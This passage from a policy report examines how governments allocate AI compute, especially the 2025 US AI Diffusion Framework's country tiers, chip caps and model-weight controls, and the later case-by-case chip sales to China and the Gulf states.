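Most of the programs select users by type of organization or scientific merit and largely let them choose what to work on. Sastry and colleagues suggest that targeted support may do more good. They draw on differential technological development, the idea of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. A government could, for example, give companies that defend computer networks cheap access to capable models. The case is strongest for dangers that get cheaper to create every year, because defenders would have a head start while the relevant abilities still required a lot of compute.

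Britain has gone furthest in this direction. The *UK Compute Roadmap* guarantees dedicated capacity for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and lets the institute decide how to use it. The guarantee doesn't specify a number of chips or hours, so it is hard to tell how much capacity the institute will get. The government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) also invited proposals from universities and the public sector in four fields, including AI for defense and national security.

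Researchers outside government have less support for safety work. The 2026 competition's priorities were medical research, fusion energy, materials science, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. A university team studying how to stop models from deceiving their users would have had to present its work under one of these priorities, most plausibly the last, or apply for a much smaller Gateway award.

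CSET describes the NAIRR pilot as particularly intended for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and NSF still lists "interpretability, security and trust" as one of the program's four goals, alongside faster discovery, a larger workforce and more capacity. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.) The most specific commitment came from a company, OpenAI, which offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. The EU's industrial routes mainly sort users by experience and project size. India has steered compute toward large models for Indian languages, and assigned 4,096 H100s to one start-up, Sarvam AI, to build one.

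There is a reasonable case against reserving much compute for safety. Officials may misjudge which research reduces risk, and a reserved share can sit idle if too few qualified people apply. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that extra compute is useful only to people with the skills to use it. Reserving a modest share and returning unused hours to the general pool would address most of these concerns.

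### Subsidies for chip factories

Governments have spent far more on chip factories than on public computers. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, plus tax credits. The European Chips Act of 2023 aims for €43 billion in public and private investment by 2030.

These laws change where companies make chips but not normally who receives them, because a factory like TSMC's in Arizona makes what its customers order. If Nvidia has 100,000 chips made in Phoenix instead of Taiwan, it still owns them and can sell them to the same cloud companies at the same price, which doesn't help a university in Ohio get one. The main American conditions also concern location, since companies that take the money may not substantially expand advanced production in China for ten years. The US government took a roughly 10 percent stake in Intel in August 2025,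 largely in exchange for grants under the act, but even that did not give officials a say in who buys Intel's chips.

More factories may eventually make chips cheaper, but without favoring any particular user. The factory subsidies therefore don't count as allocation in the way that a GPU-hour awarded to a hospital does. The European act makes one exception. If the EU formally declares a chip shortage a crisis, the Commission can require certain factories, including those with special status under the act, to fill orders for critical sectors first.

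## The country tiers of the 2025 diffusion framework

In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, his administration tried to regulate how the most advanced AI chips were distributed among all countries. This was a broader aim than supplying compute to chosen users through public computers or denying it to chosen countries through chip bans. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025. It required a license to send such chips to any foreign country, with exceptions and quotas that depended on where the buyer was based, how many chips it wanted and how well it guarded them.

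BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15, and on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text therefore shows how one government wanted to distribute compute, but there is no record of how the plan would have worked.

### Three groups of countries

The license requirement covered the more powerful of the two classes of data-center chip that BIS had defined in 2023. This class includes the A100 and H100. Most gaming chips remained exempt outside the embargoed countries.

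The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said these governments had measures to stop diversion, and that their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Companies based in the top tier could buy chips without a license after signing a one-time certificate. They had to promise not to pass the chips to anyone outside the tier or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

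The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's analysis, lists 22 of these, including China, Russia and Iran. The framework left the strict rules for them unchanged.

The middle tier contained all the other countries, more than 100 in total. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Brazil and the Gulf states. It also included 17 of the 27 EU members, such as Poland, Austria and Portugal.

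Ownership mattered as well as location. A Chinese-owned data center in France still faced a presumption of denial. The French subsidiary of a Singaporean company could not use the top-tier exception, but if the subsidiary applied for a license, BIS would presume approval.

### Caps and small orders

BIS expressed every limit in total processing performance (TPP), so one has to divide by a chip's own TPP to see how many chips a limit allowed. The H100's TPP is 15,824. The two main limits for the middle tier were then:

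Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Small-order limit: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s

BIS probably started from round numbers of H100s when it set quarterly limits for some data center operators. The limits are all exact multiples of 15,825, apparently the figure it used for one H100. The first limit, 633,000,000, is 40,000 times that number.

The country cap applied to the whole period from 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of license applications until the licensed chips reached the cap, and refuse them afterward. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and a chip stopped counting if it broke or left the country. BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100 percent if its government gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. The agency also promised to publish running totals for each country, which would have been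 a change from its usual practice of keeping license figures confidential.

The rule is unclear about whose chips counted toward the cap. Its introduction applies the cap to buyers headquartered outside the top tier, but the regulatory text can be read as also covering an American company's data center in a middle-tier country.

Each company had a small-order limit for each calendar year. A buyer under the limit needed no license, and its small orders would not have counted toward the country's cap, because BIS planned to calculate country totals from licenses. The buyer had to deal directly with the exporter rather than a distributor, and certify that it was still under the limit. Subsidiaries shared their parent's limit, so a company could not increase its allowance by openly setting up new subsidiaries.

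The limits were measured in performance, so faster chips would have used them up sooner. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a TPP of about 36,000 by its commonly reported specifications, so the country cap would have allowed only about 22,000 B200s.

### Authorized data center operators

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", an operator that BIS vetted in advance so that it could receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS opened this program to data centers in October 2024, and the framework split it into universal and national authorizations.

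Universal authorization was for companies based in the top tier. It let them build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier, within three limits on where their chips could sit:

- No more than 25 percent of the company's total AI computing power could be outside the top tier.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside the top tier.
- An American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

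An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 of them in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 (7 percent) in any one country, such as Malaysia. To place all 250,000, it would have needed sites in at least four of these countries, since three could have held only 210,000.

Those 70,000 chips exceed Malaysia's country cap. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners held roughly 10.7 million H100 equivalents around the end of 2025, and 7 percent of that is about 750,000. If all five had held universal authorization, they could together have placed 15 times a country's cap in that country. The caps would have limited the advanced compute that companies from middle-tier countries could own much more than the advanced compute those countries could host.

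Companies from the middle tier were also eligible for national authorization, but each authorization covered a single country. An authorized operator's limit rose from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, and these chips did not count toward the country cap. BIS aimed to keep each operator about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

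The table converts the limits into H100s and shows how long a cluster of each size would take to complete a training run of 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 59 days |
| Country cap with full increase | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 29 days |
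| National operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 days |
| National operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

BIS described the country caps as leaving room for any model "short of the frontier". This seems right for companies that shared a cap and built separate clusters. But one company that obtained a whole country's allocation could have finished a training run of 10^26 operations in two months. At the time, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than that.

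Among other conditions, both kinds of operator had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, vet their staff for ties to embargoed governments and have an outside assessor certify their security every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

Applicants for national authorization also had to explain how they could prove that their chips had not left the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to signals from nearby secure servers. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a few thousandths of a second can't have come from another continent.

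### One order, four routes

Suppose the framework had been in force in December 2025 and a Polish-owned company in Warsaw had wanted 6,000 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 95 million.

The small-order exception would cover only 1,700 of them that year. The limit reset every January, so the company could buy 1,700 chips in December 2025 and another 1,700 a few weeks later. It would receive the last of its 6,000 in January 2028. The exporter would have to notify BIS before any shipment of more than about 200 chips.

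One license could cover all 6,000 chips. The company would attach its purchase order, and BIS would presume approval as long as the order fit under Poland's cap. But if other Polish buyers already had licenses for 45,000 H100s, only about 4,900 would be left for the next two years. The company could reduce its order, or ask the Polish government to give assurances to the US government and seek a higher cap. Because the capacity went to whoever got a license first, Polish companies would have had a reason to order early.

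National authorization would allow up to 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, but it would hardly be worth seeking for 6,000 chips. The company would have to meet all the security conditions and give BIS a list of its customers. It might also have to wait for an agreement between the two governments, which one part of the rule treats as a requirement and another as a possibility.

The company could also rent the chips from an American cloud company with universal authorization, perhaps in a data center in Warsaw. It could then run models and train ordinary ones without permission, but the cloud company would need BIS's approval before letting it train a model covered by the control on weights. That restriction would not matter much to this buyer, since 6,000 H100s would take about 16 months to perform 10^26 operations.

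### The control on model weights

The framework also included the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Weights are easy to copy and send abroad, and controlling the chips used to train a model would achieve little if a rival could obtain its weights.

BIS required a license to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. It would presume denial for recipients based outside the top tier. American and allied companies could still store their own models' weights in a middle-tier country if the building met certain security conditions. The requirement also applied to models trained abroad on chips under American jurisdiction. A French developer that trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed a US license to send the weights to a company in India.

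Open models were exempt because BIS judged that their benefits to small businesses, independent safety researchers and others outweighed the risks for the time being. BIS also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because no one would have a reason to steal it. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If the best open model matched a closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less than that would have been exempt. The nationality of the open model's developer didn't matter, so a Chinese company could have loosened an American export control by publishing a strong model.

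The storage conditions covered slow theft of model weights over a network as well as burglary. If a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For weights that fill 2 terabytes, this rule applied to any connection carrying more than about 127 kilobytes per second, which is far slower than an ordinary home internet line.

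### Allocation, visibility and enforcement in one rule

The tiers, caps and percentage limits were allocation by denial, since the US government supplied no chips. But earlier chip controls mostly sorted destinations by whether BIS would presume approval or refusal, whereas the framework gave each middle-tier country a quantity. The weight control doesn't fit this report's definition of allocation, because it changed who could have the products of compute rather than compute itself. It does fit Sastry and colleagues' broader definition, which refers to AI capabilities.

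Visibility came mainly from the authorized operators. Twice a year they had to report which chips they had received and installed, and which they had lost, moved or sold. Operators with national authorization also had to list their current customers. Top-tier buyers had to provide much less. The exporter sent BIS a buyer's certificate only if the buyer's purchases reached about 16,000 H100s.

BIS would also have learned a good deal about computing inside the United States from the universal authorization. The limits were shares of a company's total, so an American operator would have had to report that total, including its chips at home. Biden's 2023 executive order had required similar information directly. Under the framework, a company would have reported it to get permission to build abroad, so one with no foreign plans could have avoided reporting by not applying.

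The enforcement provisions gave BIS the right to inspect records and sites, and required operators to report their own breaches. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide. BIS could also refuse it further licenses and seek the ordinary penalties for export violations. Revocation stopped future shipments but did not remove installed chips, so it would have been a stronger threat to a growing cloud company, which needs new chips every year, than to a company that already had all the chips it wanted.

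### The argument over the tiers

BIS wanted to ensure that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could not buy chips without a license in any country. The agency also argued that advanced chips and models could be stolen even in allied countries, so the largest clusters and best models should be where the risk was lowest. Letting them spread in stages would give officials time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before it spread widely.

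The designers accepted that foreign access had benefits. They wrote that foreign companies might find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead. The framework therefore placed no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces. The quotas also gave Washington bargaining power, because companies that wanted more chips had to adopt American security standards and give up Chinese suppliers.

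ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD joined middle-tier countries in opposing the rule and argued that it could push some of those countries to buy from China. In the short term, China had few chips to export. Even at the upper limit that the head of BIS gave Congress, Huawei's 2025 output would have equaled only about three countries' caps, and Chinese developers also wanted those chips.

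The companies' argument is more convincing as a forecast. BIS set quotas only through 2027, but data center buyers plan further ahead than that. A government in the middle tier could not know in 2025 what it would be allowed to buy in 2028, so it had a reason to help a second supplier even if that supplier's chips were worse. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule sent a message to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. Microsoft had interests on both sides, since the rule would have restricted its own building abroad but restricted its local competitors more.

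Nvidia complained in January 2025 that the diffusion framework would control technology already common in gaming computers. This was mostly wrong, because chips not designed or marketed for data centers already had an exemption, which the framework extended to every country outside the bottom tier.

Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, said that the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to ABC News. He called EU members an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk, and said they should be able to buy chips without limits. Under the framework, a German company moving its own servers from Dresden to Poland would have needed American authorization, although both countries are in the EU's single market. If a middle-tier member had tried to build one of the Commission's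 planned gigafactories under ordinary licenses, its about 100,000 advanced chips would have used up even a doubled country cap.

BIS could argue that EU members belong in different tiers because individual governments, not the EU, enforce export controls in Europe, and some do it better than others. But the rule gave only two general criteria for the top tier and did not assess any particular country, so Poland could not tell from it what it had failed to do or how to join Germany in that tier.

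The cap was the same for every country, whether India or Malta. India's subsidized rental scheme alone listed about 38,000 GPUs, though some were probably too old to count. BIS's answer was that India could have several national operators, each with up to 320,000 H100s by 2027. How much this helped would have depended on how fast BIS handled applications. It promised to decide complete applications for universal authorization within 30 days where appropriate, but set no such target for national ones, which also required negotiations between governments. American cloud companies could have built in India while Indian companies were still waiting.

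Some AI companies supported the rule, according to Mondaq. One of them, Anthropic, considered the small-order limit too loose and asked BIS in April 2025 to lower it. Thirty front companies with hidden owners could each have bought 1,700 H100s a year, or 51,000 in total, without a license or any effect on the country's cap. BIS would have received a certificate from each, but a smuggler would have been willing to sign a false one. A much lower limit would have caught more of these purchases, but it would also have required ordinary universities and businesses to apply for licenses. BIS expected the framework to add only 800 submissions a year, half of what it had predicted for the first chip controls in 2022, so it evidently relied on the exceptions to keep most buyers out of the licensing system.

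### Eighteen months on the books

On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had told officials not to enforce the framework. Kessler called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to work with trusted countries. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, and his administration preferred to negotiate chip sales there with individual governments. BIS also issued new guidance on Chinese chips and diversion, and the older chip controls stayed in force.

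The administration only announced that it would rescind the rule, although news reports said that it had already done so. The framework had legal force and stayed in the regulations. In August 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the certificate for top-tier buyers.

The rule still formally bound exporters, and the law firm Pillsbury says they had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A company that shipped 10,000 H100s to Brazil without a license could expect Kessler's officials not to enforce the rule, but a press release gave it less protection than a repeal would have if a later administration decided to enforce it. The status of the control on model weights was even less clear. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed it.

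In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was itself a rule. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can then vote to overturn them. If an agency could suspend a regulation by press release, it could avoid that review.

BIS formally rescinded the framework in its November 2026 rule on rented computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that this removed the worldwide licensing requirement. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS wrote in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced".

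Almost none of the framework therefore operated before it lapsed. One small part that did exist was a code for small orders in the electronic system that exporters use to declare shipments, announced in a government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. For most middle-tier buyers, though, nothing changed in practice. A Malaysian-owned company could keep importing as many H100s as it could afford until BIS introduced a license requirement for Malaysia in November 2026.

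## Chip sales decided case by case in 2025

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the diffusion framework in May 2025, it said it would issue a replacement, which took eighteen months. In the meantime, the Trump administration decided buyer by buyer who could buy advanced chips, often after bargaining with the seller or a foreign government, and later wrote some of these decisions into regulations. The largest decisions concerned China and two Gulf states, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

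### The H20 and the 15 percent share

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to fall just below the 2023 thresholds. BIS imposed the requirement by notifying the company directly, without changing the thresholds. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia (2025) told investors that officials worried that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future".

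Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a research group that accused Tencent of training a large model at a site equipped with H20s. The group thought this probably broke the existing limits on supercomputers, and it suspected the Chinese developer DeepSeek of the same. If the group was right, the older rules already prohibited some H20 sales, but nobody had stopped them.

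Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending April 27, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July it said officials had promised to grant licenses after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August President Trump announced that, as a condition, Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20 percent.

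Little of the money came in. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said late that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, according to Fortune (2025). She thought Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. But Beijing had told Chinese companies to stop buying the chips, citing security concerns, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that about 700,000 of them were idle. Nvidia's annual report put its revenue under the August licenses at about $60 million, 15 percent of which is $9 million.

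### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra, 2026). This was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The H200 also has the same TPP as the H100, with better memory.

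The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS would now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a commonly reported TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit the two chips Trump had named. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, are well above both limits.

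To get a case-by-case review, the exporter had to certify a long list of things. Among other conditions:

- The sale would not delay any American order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- The buyer was not a military user and would not rent the chips to one.
- An independent laboratory based in the United States would test a sample from every shipment before it left the country.
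- The exporter had given BIS a list of planned remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places.

The exporter also had to limit the total performance of each chip model sent to China to half of what it had shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States for use there, it could send 500,000 to China. The limit is looser than it sounds because American sales count from the chip's launch, including those from years earlier. But it does rule out another chip made only for China, like the H20, because a chip with no American sales would have a limit of zero.

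BIS reviewed applications that met every condition, but it could still refuse a license, and the rule doesn't specify what would lead to approval or refusal. The rule applied only to buyers inside China and Macau. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could apply to install H200s in Beijing, but for its data center in Malaysia it still faced a presumption of denial.

### What reached China

The first H200 license came in February 2026 and covered small amounts. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Together, the companies could buy up to 750,000 H200s, about 15 times the three-year cap the diffusion framework would have set for a country like Poland.

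Beijing ended up restricting sales more than Washington did. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials reportedly wanted to approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and to have companies run their finished models on domestic chips. Scarcity raised the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s to over 6 million yuan (about $900,000), triple the price a year earlier.

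Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Even at $20,000 a chip, which is probably too low, that is only 120,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, intermediaries had brought in chips from elsewhere, or the two anonymous sources for the 600,000 figure were wrong.

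On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China. She gave no reason. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. The licensing policy, which operated on a modest scale until Nvidia stopped shipping, remains in place.

Licensed sales may not have been the main legal channel. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times the quarter's licensed sales, although it counts orders rather than deliveries.

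### Does selling older chips slow Chinese ones?

The administration mainly argues that selling China decent American chips would leave Huawei with less revenue and fewer programmers writing software for its products. This builds on the old objection that chip bans shelter Chinese chipmakers from competition. Officials concluded that such sales could slow China's push for self-sufficiency and keep the American lead if they held back the newest generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Trump also cited American jobs and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

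Critics in both parties replied that computing power is what China lacks most. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, objected that the revenue share put a price on national security. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, warned that the revenue share gave the government an incentive to approve sales that would improve China's AI. This objection has some support, because the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would provide about four times the 16-bit computing power of all the AI chips that the head of BIS expected Huawei to make in 2025.

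Both sides can find support in what Beijing did. Its reluctance to admit the chips suggests that Chinese officials also expected imports to hurt domestic chipmakers, the effect the administration was counting on. But Beijing could prevent that harm by admitting only enough H200s to train China's best models and reserving the rest of the market for Huawei, and its reported plan looks a lot like that. The administration's argument would be much stronger if China left chip purchases to its companies.

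### Can the government charge for a license?

Under the US Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the shipper used. A 15 percent share of revenue also depends on value. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of BIS's powers, also forbids charging fees in connection with license applications.

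The government's best answer is probably that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, and a voluntary payment isn't a tax. That is not very convincing, because the companies would not have received licenses otherwise. But the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the deal, so a weak legal position might never have harmed the government.

The H200 arrangement handled this more carefully by collecting the money when the chips entered the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the January rule offered case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, so Nvidia had to import them first. They were then subject to a new 25 percent tariff on imported chips, which used the same performance thresholds as the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes broad exemptions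 for American data centers and start-ups. An import duty is easier to defend constitutionally than an export tax, although a challenger could argue that a duty falling mainly on goods in transit to China is in effect an export tax.

Routing the chips through the United States made the fee easier to defend, but it also gave Beijing another reason to reject them. Engadget reports that Chinese officials worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory.

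### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill that October. Nvidia lobbied against it, arguing that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything, and White House officials reportedly urged lawmakers to drop it. Congress left it out of the final bill in December, within days of the H200 announcement.

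Nvidia's argument was easier to make about the H20, which few American companies wanted, than about the H200. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so a wafer used for one cannot be used for the other.

The January 2026 rule adopted part of the bill's idea by requiring certification that sales to China would not delay American orders. The bill would have given an American start-up the first chance to buy the chips. Under the rule, Nvidia assesses its own order book and BIS may check it, but a start-up that thinks it has waited too long has no claim on the chips.

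### The Gulf agreements

Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE the same week BIS dropped the framework. The UAE and the United States agreed on a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, with nearly five times the capacity of New Carlisle in late 2026. Morrison Foerster noted reports that the project would involve hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Press accounts said up to 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Emirati AI company, and most of the rest to American firms operating there. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new state-backed company, starting with 18,000 of its GB300 chips.

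The announced sales still needed licenses under the 2023 rules, and buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia waited months for them. Microsoft said it received licenses in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to the UAE. In November, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026).

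Even if each GB300 had only the TPP of a B200, 35,000 of them would have a combined TPP of 1.26 billion, about 60 percent more than the framework's cap for a whole country over three years. But the framework would have allowed a single vetted operator 1.58 billion by the end of 2025, so the approvals were similar in scale to what Biden's officials had been prepared to permit. The terms changed more. The framework specified its security conditions in detail, including guard patrols and windows, whereas the department announced that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and did not publish the details.

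On July 10, 2026, BIS issued *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which let the Emirati government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 receive AI chips without a license. The rule did the same for the Emirati data centers of a list of American companies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) names Amazon, Apple and xAI among them. Other commercial buyers in the UAE still need a license or BIS's approval, and the older bans on military and weapons-related uses still apply to everyone.

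Most of the reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for easing export controls on the UAE had little to do with chip security. BIS cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and its trade with and investments in the United States. It also credited the country with an effective export control system. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS added that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

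G42 and Core42 have until April 6, 2027, to become American companies, or they must apply to keep their status. The rule doesn't define what becoming American means. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) quotes June Park, a political economist, who says it could involve moving headquarters, acquiring an American parent or changing shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring.

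The war also exposed data centers to attack, a risk that controls on theft and resale do not address. EnterpriseAM reports that attacks struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and that by September Amazon had said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there.

### The American AI exports program

The administration preferred to promote exports to other countries rather than set quotas for them. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which lets groups of companies propose packages of chips, data center equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. In October the Commerce Department asked the public how the program should work.

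The program allocates chips by supplying them, and it relies on the same bargaining position as the diffusion framework. The framework made foreign companies give up Chinese equipment to get more American chips, while the program offers them a complete American system on easier terms. Each package still has to comply with export controls, so a buyer in Riyadh could win federal financing and still need a license from BIS for the chips.

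### A license compared with a quota

Officials can fit a negotiated license to the buyer. The framework gave India and Malta the same cap, whereas an official deciding on one data center can ask who will run it, require a list of its remote customers, and approve the next 30,000 chips only after the first 30,000 have reached their intended destination. Officials can also negotiate for things that a published cap can't secure, such as the UAE's promised investments, and can respond to events. BIS could, for example, treat the UAE differently after a war without rewriting the rules for every country.

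The main drawback of deciding sales case by case is that nobody can plan. The H20 went from legal to restricted to licensed within about five months. Nvidia could not foresee even its own results. Its August 2026 forecast assumed no data center computing revenue from China in the quarter that then brought in $2.4 billion. Personal connections add to the uncertainty. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the H200 decision as a sign of the strong relationship between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia announced the halt in sales to China within days of Huang's departure.

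The diffusion framework was also hard to plan around, but a company in Warsaw could at least read the rule and estimate how many chips it might get. In November 2026 BIS claimed that a restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies had applied since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that this may surprise firms that had thought the published rules permitted such rentals.

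Case-by-case decisions also make equal treatment harder. In November 2025 the Saudi and Emirati companies each got the same number of chips. Eight months later the UAE had license-free access but Saudi Arabia did not. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* says no other Middle Eastern state has that status, including Israel, which had fought Iran alongside the United States. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as better Emirati export controls, but BIS has not published a standard that Saudi Arabia could try to meet.

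The public record is thinnest for the most consequential chip sales. The framework would have had BIS publish running totals of licensed chips for each capped country. Under case-by-case licensing, the public learned about the ten Chinese buyers and their 75,000-chip limits from press reports, and it still can't see which applications BIS refused. The missing information matters particularly for sales to the Gulf, where critics have raised conflicts of interest. In its July rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment fund. In 2025 MGX had invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. The payment does not show that the family's business affected any license. But without published criteria to compare the decisions against, outsiders cannot rule that out, and officials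 who decided on the merits cannot easily show that they did.

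## Identifying who rents computing power

The chip bans restricted purchases of advanced chips but largely didn't cover remote use. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy H100s could rent time on them in Malaysia or Virginia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this guidance as widely cited.

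In October 2023 BIS began requiring a license to send advanced chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review points out that the rule did not specify whether this covered chips that another company owned and rented to such an entity. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Smuggling probably explains some of those imports, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent legally.

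The US government tried two approaches to rented computing power. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In November 2026 it began requiring licenses for chips in foreign data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

### An order about hackers

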